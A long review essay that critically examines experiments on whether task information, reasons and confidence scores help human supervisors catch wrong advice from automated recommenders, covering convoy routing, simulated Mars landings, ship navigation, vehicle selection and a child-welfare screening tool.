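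The projection results also depend on which averages are used. The separate analysis of the first experiment gives an average of 6.15 for participants who saw report age, not 8.10. With the lower figure, the fall to 2.00 would not be statistically significant. Wright and colleagues scored projection both for whichever route a participant took and for the correct route only, which may explain the two figures. The comprehension gains are significant with either set of averages.

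In the first experiment, Wright and colleagues report that projection improved steadily as the display gave more information about the recommender's reasoning. Their statistics for this trend match the average of 8.10. If the average is 6.15, a trend this strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Even with the higher average, participants who saw report age did not differ significantly from those who saw only reasons, so there is only weak evidence that report age helped people forecast.

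### Better awareness without better decisions

In the first experiment, participants who saw report age had the highest average scores for perception and projection, but they rejected fewer bad detours than participants who saw only reasons. If the awareness scores measured what people needed to know to catch bad advice, the group that saw report age should have rejected more.

By contrast, participants who saw reasons without report age judged detours much better than those who saw no reasons, but their awareness did not reliably improve at any level, and their average perception score was the lowest in either experiment. The reasons may have helped them check one important fact without improving their general knowledge of the situation.

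The comparison between the two experiments does not support the argument, because better comprehension did not go with better judgement. Among participants who saw no reasons, the extra task information went with better comprehension and many more rejections of bad detours, but also with many more rejections of good detours, so d′ barely changed. Among those who also saw report age, comprehension improved by about four points while d′ fell slightly.

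These comparisons use group averages, so they do not show whether the individuals with the best awareness made the best decisions. There is some evidence that they did, because in each experiment the kind of spatial ability associated with better route decisions was also associated with higher awareness scores. In the second experiment, though, spatial orientation accounted for about 21% of the variation in comprehension but only 6% of the variation in decisions.

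Such results do not show that awareness caused the better decisions, because the same ability could improve both. In the second experiment, the people with a low potential for complacency rejected more bad detours and also had higher perception scores. General attentiveness is a more likely explanation for both results than better perception leading to better decisions, because no one can judge whether a detour is necessary by noticing a dump truck.

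### Why awareness and decisions can come apart

The simplest explanation is that the questions did not cover what participants needed to know. Before they chose a route, nobody asked them whether the hazard on the planned road had cleared. The perception questions were about roadside details, and the other questions were about the route participants had already chosen.

A participant who missed the commander's message and took a needless detour could still accurately say that they chose it to avoid fog, even though the fog had gone. They could also correctly judge the detour to be safe, as the instructions in the first experiment had assured them, so neither answer would reveal the mistake.

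This explains how someone could score well and still accept bad detours, but not why the groups differed. In the first experiment, participants who saw no reasons accepted the most detours. If taking the detour made the projection questions easier, they should have scored best, but they had the lowest average.

Attention may also have moved from the route decisions to the road, as Wright and colleagues suspect it did among participants who saw report age. They considered whether the display had instead made route decisions easier and left more time to watch the road, but thought this unlikely because the route decisions got worse. Under either explanation, participants watching the road more closely should probably also have found more hostile targets, but they didn't.

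A third possibility is that participants knew the facts but did not weigh them properly. In the second experiment, a participant could know that the planned road had a possible roadside bomb and that the detour had two lesser hazards, yet still reject a good detour because two hazards seemed worse than one. Comprehension questions that ask participants to identify hazards do not test whether they can compare the hazards.

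People can also read evidence against the advice correctly and still fail to use it, as one participant did in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. Improving people's awareness does little good if it also makes them less willing or able to act on what they know.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let A be the share of wrong recommendations for which the supervisor knows the fact that makes the advice wrong. Let u be the chance of rejecting the advice when they know that fact, and g the chance of rejecting it when they don't. Then:

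share of wrong advice rejected = A × u + (1 − A) × g

Suppose that when the advice is wrong, a supervisor knows the relevant fact 60% of the time. They reject the advice in 90% of those cases and 10% of the others, or 58% overall. A fuller display raises the share of cases in which they know the fact to 80%, but the added material makes the fact seem less decisive, so they reject the advice in 60% of those cases, while the rate for the others stays at 10%. The supervisor now rejects only 50% of wrong advice, despite being better informed.

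Awareness scores can at best estimate A, and only if the questions cover the relevant fact. The convoy scores did not measure A directly, so we cannot tell from them whether report age reduced people's knowledge of that fact or their use of it.

### Awareness and active control

People's awareness also depends on how much of the task they do themselves. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task that people performed with an expert system, a program designed to make decisions as a specialist would. When the system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had while the system was working.

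Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. To plan a route, a person has to find the hazards, compare the roads and think about what might happen. Someone who only monitors a system's choice may see the same information without doing any of this, so adding information to the screen may not restore the awareness that comes from making the decision.

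This could plausibly explain why information had weak effects in the convoy experiments, but those experiments did not test it, because Wright and colleagues gave all participants the same degree of control in order to study the effects of information. They hoped that seeing the recommender's reasons would get people involved in the decision again. The improvement in d′ in the first experiment is consistent with that, although comprehension did not reliably improve.

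Endsley and Kiris's result also concerns a different kind of failure, in which an expert system stops working and people have to take over. The main question then is how quickly and well they can do so. When a recommender is still working but gives wrong advice, that advice may look just like right advice, so a supervisor can miss the failure altogether.

The link between awareness and decision time also doesn't show that one causes the other. Passive monitoring could reduce awareness and separately leave people out of practice at making decisions. In that case, improving their awareness would solve only part of the problem.

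### What other experiments found

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, nine of which measured situation awareness. Five of the nine found that transparency improved it on at least one measure or in at least one experiment, four found no effect, and none found a loss. The review excluded technical reports, so this count omits the Army report on the convoy experiments.

This is moderately good evidence that showing people how a system works can improve their awareness. The lack of reported losses is reassuring, but small experiments can easily miss a modest loss. The 17 studies had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 used people with no expertise in the task.

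The type of explanation seems to affect situation awareness. The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control room operators. In the first, the more transparent displays reported which equipment had failed, and operators performed better with them but showed no measured gain in awareness. In the second, the displays also explained why the equipment had failed, and both performance and awareness improved.

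In the third experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant, and separate displays showed its current and past actions. Operators' awareness did not improve, and they became worse at detecting problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention.

How researchers measure awareness can also change the result. In a study of missions that combined a crewed helicopter with drones, transparency improved awareness when researchers tested what participants knew, but not when participants rated their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than their actual awareness. If so, self-ratings are a poor way to tell whether a supervisor could catch wrong advice.

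Of the six studies about responding to a system's proposals, the helicopter study was also the only one that measured awareness. Three of the six found that transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. Most of the evidence that transparency improves these decisions therefore comes from experiments that did not measure awareness. This evidence supports giving supervisors useful information, but it does not show that the information helps by improving awareness.

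Across all types of task, five studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. In three of them, performance improved while awareness improved or stayed the same. In the other two, neither improved. These results fit the idea that awareness helps performance, but they also fit the idea that a good display improves each independently.

Experimenters could test this better by questioning supervisors right after a decision, as Manzey and colleagues did, about the specific fact that makes a recommendation wrong. In the convoy task, they could then compare how often people rejected bad detours when they knew the hazard was gone and when they did not. Because regular questions might prompt people to read the messages more carefully, one group should make the same decisions and be questioned only at the end.

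## Task information given before the recommendation

A supervisor who judges the situation before seeing the recommendation has an answer to compare with it, while one who sees the recommendation first may spend the remaining time looking for something wrong with it. If the supervisor's answer and the recommendation differ, at least one is wrong, and a closer look is probably worthwhile.

How much a disagreement reveals depends on how accurate both sides are. Suppose there are two possible answers, the supervisor's own judgement is right with probability r, the recommender is right with probability s, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the advice is wrong is:

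r(1 − s) ÷ [r(1 − s) + s(1 − r)]

| Supervisor right alone | Recommender right | Advice wrong overall | Advice wrong when they disagree | Advice wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 60% | 40% | 79% | 11% |
| 85% | 90% | 10% | 39% | 2% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% | 14% | 7% |

When an accurate supervisor works with a poor recommender, a disagreement nearly doubles the chance that the advice is wrong, and an agreement cuts it to about a quarter. The supervisor can then focus most checks on disagreements. A poor supervisor working with a good recommender learns much less from a disagreement, because the advice is still right about six times out of seven.

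Task information can improve the supervisor's first judgement, which makes it more useful to compare that judgement with the recommendation. But the comparison can reveal mistakes only if the supervisor and the recommender make different ones. If both rely on the same outdated fog report, they will agree on the wrong answer. A supervisor who sees the recommendation before judging may also adopt the recommender's mistakes, which is the main argument for giving task information first.

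Many experiments ask for a judgement before giving the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this sequence a classic framework, the judge-advisor system. In that study, people used a profile to make a prediction about a person, rated their confidence, saw an AI system's prediction and explanation, and then decided again. Comparing the two decisions shows whether the advice changed someone's mind. But when the advice matches a person's first answer, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on it, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out.

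People are harder to persuade when they are confident in their first judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 decisions by 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI system's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the system's answer by 0.58. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident.

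The analysis controlled for whether the person and the system were right, so confidence seems to have made people resist advice for reasons other than its quality. This resistance protects supervisors when their confidence is justified but harms them otherwise. The evidence is tentative because the researchers chose this analysis after the experiment and few people took part.

*First Impressions* (2026), a study of where to place AI summaries in online shopping, cites earlier work in which people followed AI advice that conflicted with both their own assessment and expert advice, which left them and their partners worse off.

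### Judging a landing on Mars

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested whether task information, which they call context, helps people judge a recommendation. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe along a proposed path. Each person judged ten landings, in this order:

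1. People who received context saw three screens, showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Some only viewed the screens, while others also answered a question about each one.
2. These people judged whether the conditions were safe or risky, and then learned the recommender's verdict on the conditions.
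3. Everyone saw six charts describing the landing path, such as its speed and heating, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. Half of the participants also had to rate each chart. Everyone then decided whether to go ahead or abort.
4. Everyone saw the recommender's decision and made a final one.

People without context started at step 3. The study had two phases with 90 people in each. The recommender always made the right landing decision in one phase and was right 60% of the time in the other, where it failed in particular weather conditions that participants did not know about.

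| Effect of context on | Recommender always right | Recommender right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the advice | Rose from 60–85% to 80–95% | Changed from 60–75% to 55–70% (not significant) |
| Final agreement | About 90% with or without context | No significant change overall |
| Final agreement with wrong advice | No wrong advice to accept | Fell towards 40% |
| Trust in the recommender's abilities | No clear change | No significant change |
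| Effort and mental demand | Higher | Higher |

When the recommender was always right, people given context made better first decisions. Those without it changed their minds more often after seeing the advice, so all groups ended at about 90% accuracy.

In this phase, people without context corrected a mistake every time they switched to the recommender's answer, so the phase could not show overreliance. They did depend on the advice more than people with context, and would have done badly if it had been wrong. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (2022), an earlier paper on this phase, describes them as over-relying on the recommender.

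In the phase with the 60% recommender, someone who made every decision correctly would agree with the recommender 60% of the time, so Srivastava and colleagues treated 60% agreement as the ideal. The overall agreement rate is a weak measure, though, because a person could also reach 60% by accepting all four wrong recommendations and only two of the six right ones, making eight mistakes in ten landings.

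As people received more context, their final agreement with wrong advice fell significantly, while their agreement with right advice rose towards 100%. If both changes are real, people became better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more reluctant to accept advice. However, Srivastava and colleagues reported a separate significance test only for wrong advice. People with context still accepted roughly two in five wrong recommendations, although the researchers had designed the errors so that novices could detect them.

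### What the context groups received

The study compares people who had context with people who had none. Everyone made a decision before seeing the recommender's, so the study does not isolate the effect of seeing the same facts before rather than after the advice.

Besides facts, people with context also received the recommender's verdict on the conditions, after they had judged the conditions themselves. That verdict was right in both phases, even when the recommender's later decision about the landing was wrong. A participant who understood little of the three screens could still remember that the conditions were risky.

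Srivastava and colleagues write that the recommender's errors "were all risky". If they mean that it approved landings that people should have aborted, participants may have been able to spot its mistakes from its earlier verdict on the conditions. Some of the benefit could then come from that accurate warning rather than from participants' own understanding of satellites and dust storms.

A study testing the effect of order would give everyone the same screens and charts, but vary whether the screens came before or after the recommendation. It would separately vary whether people had to record a decision before seeing the recommendation. The apartment-price experiments hint that making an estimate first helps, but that evidence comes from comparing separate experiments.

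In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, and the researchers set out to measure the effects of extra information and of recommendations separately. They note that earlier studies had provided the two together, which could give people less say in the decision and encourage automation bias. Information without a recommendation might therefore serve some supervisors better. They would not be misled by wrong advice, though they would also miss correct advice that could fix their mistakes.

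The participants in the Mars study also differed from working supervisors. They were online volunteers with no experience of planning landings, and they had no time limit. They completed six practice landings and had to reach a set standard before continuing, so the results leave out people who found the task too hard. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a real mission commander would have much more expertise. An expert might need the context screens less or benefit more from them.

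### Trust, workload and knowing where the recommender fails

The 2023 paper states that context accurately calibrated people's trust, meaning that it matched their trust to the recommender's reliability. The trust scores provide little support for this. In both phases, people gave the recommender similar trust ratings whether or not they had context. With the less reliable recommender, trust fell slightly as context increased, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

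People can rely on advice more selectively without changing their general opinion of the recommender. If they can see a particular landing is dangerous, they can reject advice to go ahead while still thinking the recommender is fairly good. The trust questionnaire came after the last landing and covered the recommender as a whole, so it would miss this selectivity.

Context made the task more demanding in both phases, which is plausible because people given context had three more screens to read and another judgement to make. With the accurate recommender, they reported less frustration and thought they had performed better. Srivastava and colleagues write that context raised people's confidence in their own performance in both phases, but their test found no significant difference in the phase with the less reliable recommender.

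The claim that participants found the recommender's weak point is also stronger than the evidence. According to *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the 2024 journal version, participants could "pinpoint the limitations and boundaries" of the recommender's abilities. The researchers inferred this from participants' decisions, without asking them when the recommender failed.

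A person could reject every dangerous landing by reading the charts and the weather without noticing that the recommender's errors all occurred in similar weather. Noticing this pattern matters when the supervisor has to decide in advance which recommendations to check. Researchers could test for this by showing people the weather and asking, before the recommender gives its decision, whether it is likely to be right. Improvement over the ten landings would also suggest that people were learning the recommender's limits.

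### Context compared with explanations

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared context with explanations, using the same task and the 60% recommender. The 180 participants received context, an explanation, both or neither. The explanation was one sentence, given with the recommendation, that cited two or three of the charts. When the recommendation was wrong, the cited charts contradicted it or were ambiguous, so a careful reader might notice the error.

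People given neither context nor an explanation made the right final decision about 70% of the time. People given context, an explanation or both were right about 80% of the time. Each of these three groups did significantly better than the group given neither, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. Final agreement with the recommender did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

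Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context reduces overreliance more than explanations do, because people who saw only an explanation switched to the recommender's answer slightly more often. But their measure counts every switch, including those that corrected a wrong first decision. People with context may have switched less because their first decisions were better, so they had fewer mistakes to correct.

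The accuracy figures are also evidence against treating the extra switches as overreliance. People who saw only an explanation had the same information for their first decision as people with neither aid, so the two groups should have started about equally accurate. The explanation group finished about ten percentage points higher, which suggests that explanations helped people decide when to switch. To show that context protects people better against overreliance, the researchers would need to count only the switches from a correct first decision to wrong advice.

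The comparison itself has weaknesses. The paper gives the chance of such large differences in switching as less than 0.01%, but the test result it reports corresponds to about 2%. The test also covers all four groups at once, so it does not establish a difference between context and explanations. The data for the group with context alone and the group with neither aid came from the earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants across all four groups. The paper again concludes that context helped people find the conditions in which the recommender failed, but again reports no direct measure of this.

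Having to rate each chart made people more accurate in this analysis, a statistically significant effect. According to the text, however, only the type of aid mattered. Rating the charts also accounted for most of the extra time. The improved accuracy fits Endsley and Kiris's idea that people gain more from working through information than from looking at it, but rating showed no significant benefit in either phase of the original study.

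### Information the recommender lacks

In the Mars study, the context matched the information the recommender used. Supervisors may have more to contribute when they have information the recommender lacks, because the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Supervisors can benefit from knowing when the recommender's data have become unreliable. Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*. Seventeen people replanned the routes of surveillance aircraft and other sensors by hand, with a decision aid that was right 80% of the time, or with the same aid plus a display of the factors that affected its reliability. Good advice improved their coverage of the area compared with planning by hand, and bad advice made performance worse. The display reduced the loss from bad advice.

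The display was part of the decision aid, so people probably saw the context alongside the recommendation. If so, supervisors can benefit from context without judging the situation first. But the experiment had only 17 participants, so it gives little idea of how large the benefit is.

Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens when people have facts the AI system cannot use. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses with the help of a statistical model that used each house's location, size and number of rooms. About half of the participants also saw a photograph of the house, and all of them knew that the model had not used photographs. The table shows the average error for the 101 people whose answers the researchers analysed.

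| Estimate | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person after seeing the model's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People with photographs were still less accurate than the model when they worked alone, but their final estimates were significantly better than the model's. People without photographs did not significantly improve on the model. A supervisor can therefore improve on a recommender that is usually more accurate, as long as the supervisor has useful information that the recommender lacks.

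Photographs also seem to have helped people recognise when to trust their own estimates. When a person's first estimate was closer than the model's, using it instead of the model's would have reduced the error. A later analysis of the same data found that people with photographs achieved 45% of this possible improvement, compared with 34% for people without them. Both groups lost some of the gain by making other estimates worse.

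Hemmer and colleagues had all participants give their own estimate before seeing the model's, to keep them mentally engaged, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of order either. They also told participants exactly what information the model lacked, which supervisors of real systems may not know.

### Overriding wrong scores in child welfare

Real decisions can show whether experienced staff use independent information in this way. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some inputs and display scores that were too high or too low.

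Staff could still use what the caller had told them and look up the county's records. They presumably heard about a case before they saw its score, since the tool needed the children's identities to calculate it, but nobody recorded what they thought at that stage.

When the displayed score was wrong, staff often acted in line with the correct one. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

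Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated overestimated cases less often than correctly scored ones in the highest group of scores, but about as often in the other groups. The tool flagged some cases with high scores, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close these without investigation. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

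Access to independent information protected staff much better against scores that were too low than against scores that were too high. A worrying fact that the tool missed may be easier to notice than a lack of evidence for a high score. Staff may also have been cautious because failing to investigate a child at risk is a serious mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well partly because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and so knew how to interpret the records. People who start work after the tool is in place might not learn that skill. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation could have exposed the fault, or made staff less likely to look at the original records.

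The study examines real decisions with real consequences, but it does so retrospectively and without experimental control. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the correct score is also only a prediction. The results also don't show that staff recognised the tool's mistakes. Staff may have just responded to an alarming call or record, which is enough to protect a child even if nobody notices that the score is wrong.

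### Why the convoy results were different

In the second convoy experiment, people given extra task information accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often, and d′ hardly changed. In the Mars study, people given context accepted wrong advice less often, and there was no sign that they accepted right advice less often.

The most likely reason is how the information related to the quality of the advice. Suppose a supervisor accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1. If an unfavourable fact is added to every piece of advice and lowers the impression it makes by half a standard deviation, the supervisor accepts 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, and d′ is still 1. If the added information instead improves the impression of right advice by half a standard deviation and worsens that of wrong advice by half a standard deviation,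 the supervisor accepts 93% and 31%, and d′ rises to 2.

The extra facts in the convoy experiment were much like the unfavourable fact in this example. They were possible hazards on the detour, so they counted against the detour whether or not it was the right choice. In the Mars study, the conditions could be safe or risky, and the context screens included the weather that made the recommender fail. A photograph can likewise make a house seem worth more or less than the model's estimate.

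The Mars participants also had more help in using what they saw. Each time, they judged whether conditions were safe or risky and then learned the right answer. During practice, they also learned whether their landing decisions had been correct. Convoy participants had to compare several hazards on two roads while other messages arrived and they watched for hostile targets. The lack of a time limit on Mars probably explains less of the difference, because the convoy simulation paused while participants chose a route.

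In the Mars task, people without context also judged before seeing the advice, yet they accepted more of the wrong advice, so judging first cannot explain why context helped. Judging first might not have prevented the wrong rejections in the convoy task either. A supervisor who compared the two roads before seeing a proposal would still have seen two possible hazards on the detour and one on the planned road.

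## Reasons, confidence scores and evidence shown with the advice

Information that arrives together with a recommendation can help the supervisor check that recommendation. How good the check is depends on what the recommender shows. Suppose it proposes a detour because of fog:

- If it gives its reason, the supervisor can compare the fog with the commander's messages.
- If it reports 80% confidence, the supervisor has nothing to compare. Only a long record of decisions could reveal whether advice given with 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time.
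- If it shows a recent picture of the road, the supervisor can look for the fog.

An addition is informative only if it is more likely to appear with right advice than with wrong advice, or the reverse:

odds that the advice is right, after seeing the addition = odds before × (chance of seeing it with right advice ÷ chance of seeing it with wrong advice)

If a recommender is right three times out of four, the odds that a given recommendation is right are 3 to 1. If its explanations are equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, a convincing explanation leaves those odds unchanged and is no reason to accept more advice. Suppose instead that the recommender shows pictures, which contradict 60% of its wrong recommendations and, because some are unclear, seem to contradict 5% of its right ones. When a supervisor sees a contradiction, the odds fall from 3 to 1 in favour of the recommendation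 to 4 to 1 against.

### Reasons and confidence in one experiment

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested reasons and confidence together. In 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and visibility to others, how much each of these counted in that mission, and conditions along the way, such as rain. The recommender was right 75% of the time. After each mission, the students learned whether they and the recommender had been right.

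In half of the missions, participants saw a basic display of how the recommender weighed the three factors. In the other half, they also saw how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. The recommender made errors when it left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, so participants could use the fuller display to spot its errors. If it had left out rain, for example, the rain symbol would appear on the map but not on the graph of its scores.

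About half of the participants also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these meant 90% and 60%.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85% | 28% | 1.79 | −0.23 |
| Fuller reasons | 91% | 27% | 2.18 | −0.40 |
| Basic, with confidence | 87% | 28% | 1.83 | −0.27 |
| Fuller reasons, with confidence | 91% | 27% | 2.13 | −0.39 |

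With the fuller reasons, participants were better at telling right advice from wrong, almost entirely because they accepted more of the right advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, although the display contained the information they needed to see that it was wrong. They also decided about a second faster and rated their workload slightly lower.

They may have relied on the graph without comparing it with the map, which would also explain the faster decisions. A graph based on a miscalculation is just as clear, but it supports the wrong vehicle.

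Among people who saw no confidence information, the fuller reasons raised overall accuracy from about 82% to 86%. The same people had been right 84% of the time in practice missions without a recommender. The advice therefore seems to have added nothing to their accuracy when it came with the basic display, though 20 practice missions give only a rough estimate of their accuracy alone.

Reasons had a similar effect in an earlier experiment with the same kind of task. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 193 people a recommender that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. Some people saw only its final scores for each vehicle, while others also saw how it had calculated them.

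Among people who saw only the scores, those with the less reliable recommender made worse use of its correct advice than those with the more reliable one. Seeing the calculations removed most of this difference but did not help people catch the more reliable recommender's rare mistakes. People who saw the calculations rejected 65% of that recommender's wrong advice, compared with 67% among people who saw only the scores. Those who saw the calculations rejected 76% of the less reliable recommender's wrong advice, perhaps because checking seemed more worthwhile when errors were common.

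### Why confidence scores did so little

Confidence information had no overall effect on any outcome in the 2024 experiment, but participants did use it. When the recommender was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its right advice and 36% of its wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% and 26%. They told right advice from wrong about equally well in both cases (d′ of 1.80 and 1.87), but were less inclined to accept advice when the recommender was somewhat confident (c of −0.23, compared with −0.53).

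Adjusting c in this way was sensible because high confidence was three times as common among right recommendations (45 of every 75) as among wrong ones (5 of every 25). High confidence therefore raised the odds that the advice was right from 3:1 to 9:1. When the recommender was only somewhat confident, the odds fell to 1.5:1.

But participants did not adjust enough to the recommender's confidence. If both errors are equally serious, someone with their d′ should aim for a c of about −0.2 when the recommender is somewhat confident and −1.2 when it is highly confident. Participants were close to ideal with somewhat confident advice but much too ready to reject highly confident advice. They were right about 88% of the time when the advice was highly confident, and would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted all of it.

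Even perfect use of the scores would have raised accuracy only slightly. By the same calculation, a supervisor with a d′ of 1.9 who always sets c at the best level would be right about 86% of the time without confidence information and 88% with it. A gain that small could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

Confidence information is more useful when a low score means that the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. The recommender was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots who saw its confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right. In the vehicle task, even the lower-confidence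 advice was right more often than not.

Confidence scores can also match reliability too poorly to be much use. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 56 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of a recommender. Half saw a confidence score for each recommendation.

| Difficulty | Advice to turn that was right | Confidence shown |
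|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 75–80% |
| Medium | 73% | 70–74% |
| Hard | 59% | 65–69% |

Someone who believed the scores would have expected at least one in five easy recommendations to be wrong, but none were. The scores also made hard recommendations look almost as reliable as medium ones.

People who saw the scores accepted 76.2% of the right advice to turn and 60.6% of the wrong advice. Those who didn't see them accepted 74.5% and 51.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and there is no sign in these averages that the scores helped people tell right advice from wrong (d′ was 0.44 with the scores and 0.63 without). People may also have learned little from the scores that they didn't already know. Across both groups, they accepted 80.6% of the advice on easy problems and 64.3% on hard ones.

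### Knowing what the recommender considers

The other experiment by Pharmer and colleagues is more encouraging. Ships' navigators normally avoid a collision by turning right and passing behind the other ship, but turning left is sometimes safer or more efficient. In an earlier study, participants accepted only 48% of correct advice to turn left. The researchers then changed the recommender to take the navigation rules into account, and told 72 new participants that it did. These participants accepted 61%.

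Overall, they accepted 72% of correct advice to turn, up from 66% in the earlier study, and 68% of wrong advice, down from 85%. Someone who sees advice to turn left might suspect that the recommender has ignored the rules. The instructions may have made the advice easier to accept by removing that doubt.

However, such instructions cannot show whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Participants accepted 72% of right recommendations and 68% of wrong ones, a d′ of only about 0.1, so they could barely tell the two apart. Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, so this estimate is rough. The instructions also may not have caused the improvement. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the old and new versions, and they changed the recommender's method along with the instructions.

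The researchers treat reliance as better calibrated when the acceptance rate is closer to the recommender's 87.5% reliability. But matching the two rates is a poor goal, because a person could do it by accepting 87.5% of the advice at random. Accepting more advice helped here only because most of it was good.

It is also unclear how harmful the wrong advice was. In the experiment with confidence scores, ships passed at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels when people followed wrong advice, but only about 21 pixels when they rejected it. Wrong advice should not be so much safer to follow than to reject, so either the published figures are reversed or the advice was poor for some reason other than safety.

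### Reasons that miss the error

In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues (2024) found that reasons made people worse at judging advice. They based their task on the convoy experiments. In an online study, 90 people each made 19 choices between a planned route and an alternative recommended by a simulated AI system. A map showed both routes and the location of a disruption. The advice was right 15 times and wrong four times, when the disruption was not on the planned route.

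Some participants also saw what the disruption was, such as an accident or snowfall, and why the system recommended changing course. They accepted wrong advice about 25 percentage points more often than the other participants, and right advice about 5 points less often. If the two groups were about the same size, these differences and the overall acceptance rates imply that d′ was roughly 1.4 without the extra information and roughly 0.5 with it.

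These reasons could not expose the error, because they described the type of disruption and participants had to notice its location. In the first convoy experiment, people knew what to look for in the commander's messages because the reasons named the hazard, and discrimination improved. In the traffic task, the map already showed everything participants needed, and the reasons may have drawn their attention away from it.

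Harbarth and colleagues suggest this interpretation, but also mention earlier evidence that people can trust an empty explanation as much as a real one. They did not record where participants looked, so they cannot tell whether the reasons distracted people or merely made the advice seem plausible.

Participants' descriptions of themselves did not match their choices. Those who saw reasons scored lower on a questionnaire about their potential for complacency (3.17 vs. 3.46 on a five-point scale). The difference was mainly in their willingness to hand work over to an AI system, not in their willingness to neglect monitoring. Neither part of the questionnaire was significantly related to how much wrong advice people accepted.

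About 88% of participants said they had not trusted the system blindly. People who expected the system to be useful accepted more wrong advice, but only among those who saw reasons. People with a good opinion of the system may have taken its reasons as confirmation.

### Information without advice, or only on request

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* tested the effect of extra information on 142 students, using another version of the vehicle task. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Some saw no extra information, some saw the system's scores for each vehicle, and some saw both the scores and the calculations behind them.

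The researchers expected extra information to help more when there was no recommendation, but it appeared to help more when there was one. Among people who received recommendations, those with the extra information chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, significantly more often than those without it. When there were no recommendations, people with the extra information chose correctly 86% of the time, which was not significantly different from people without it. The two effects did not differ significantly when compared directly, so these results do not establish that extra information helps only alongside recommendations.

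There was slight evidence that recommendations reduce scrutiny. After each mission, people with extra information had to say whether that information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them. Having to answer this question may have made them inspect the information more closely, so the effect could be larger for supervisors who aren't asked it.

Leaving out the recommendation also lowered people's accuracy in choosing the right vehicle, from 89% to 85% across all displays. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, so people with recommendations did better than either people or the recommender alone.

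Another option is to let supervisors decide how much to see. They might read reasons more carefully if they had asked for them. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. Participants asked for the fuller reasons in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Many never asked, including 21 in the second experiment.

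Having the choice did not improve discrimination compared with always seeing either display. One reason may be that the fuller display brought no clear overall gain in these experiments. Another is that people had to decide when they needed it. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult. But a mission can look easy because the person and the recommender have both overlooked the same condition, and then neither gives any sign that a check is needed.

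Participants also asked for reasons about as often when a mistake would cost them little of their bonus (37%) as when it would cost them more (40%). The checking rule suggests they should have asked more often when more was at stake. Perhaps the difference in money was too small to matter to them.

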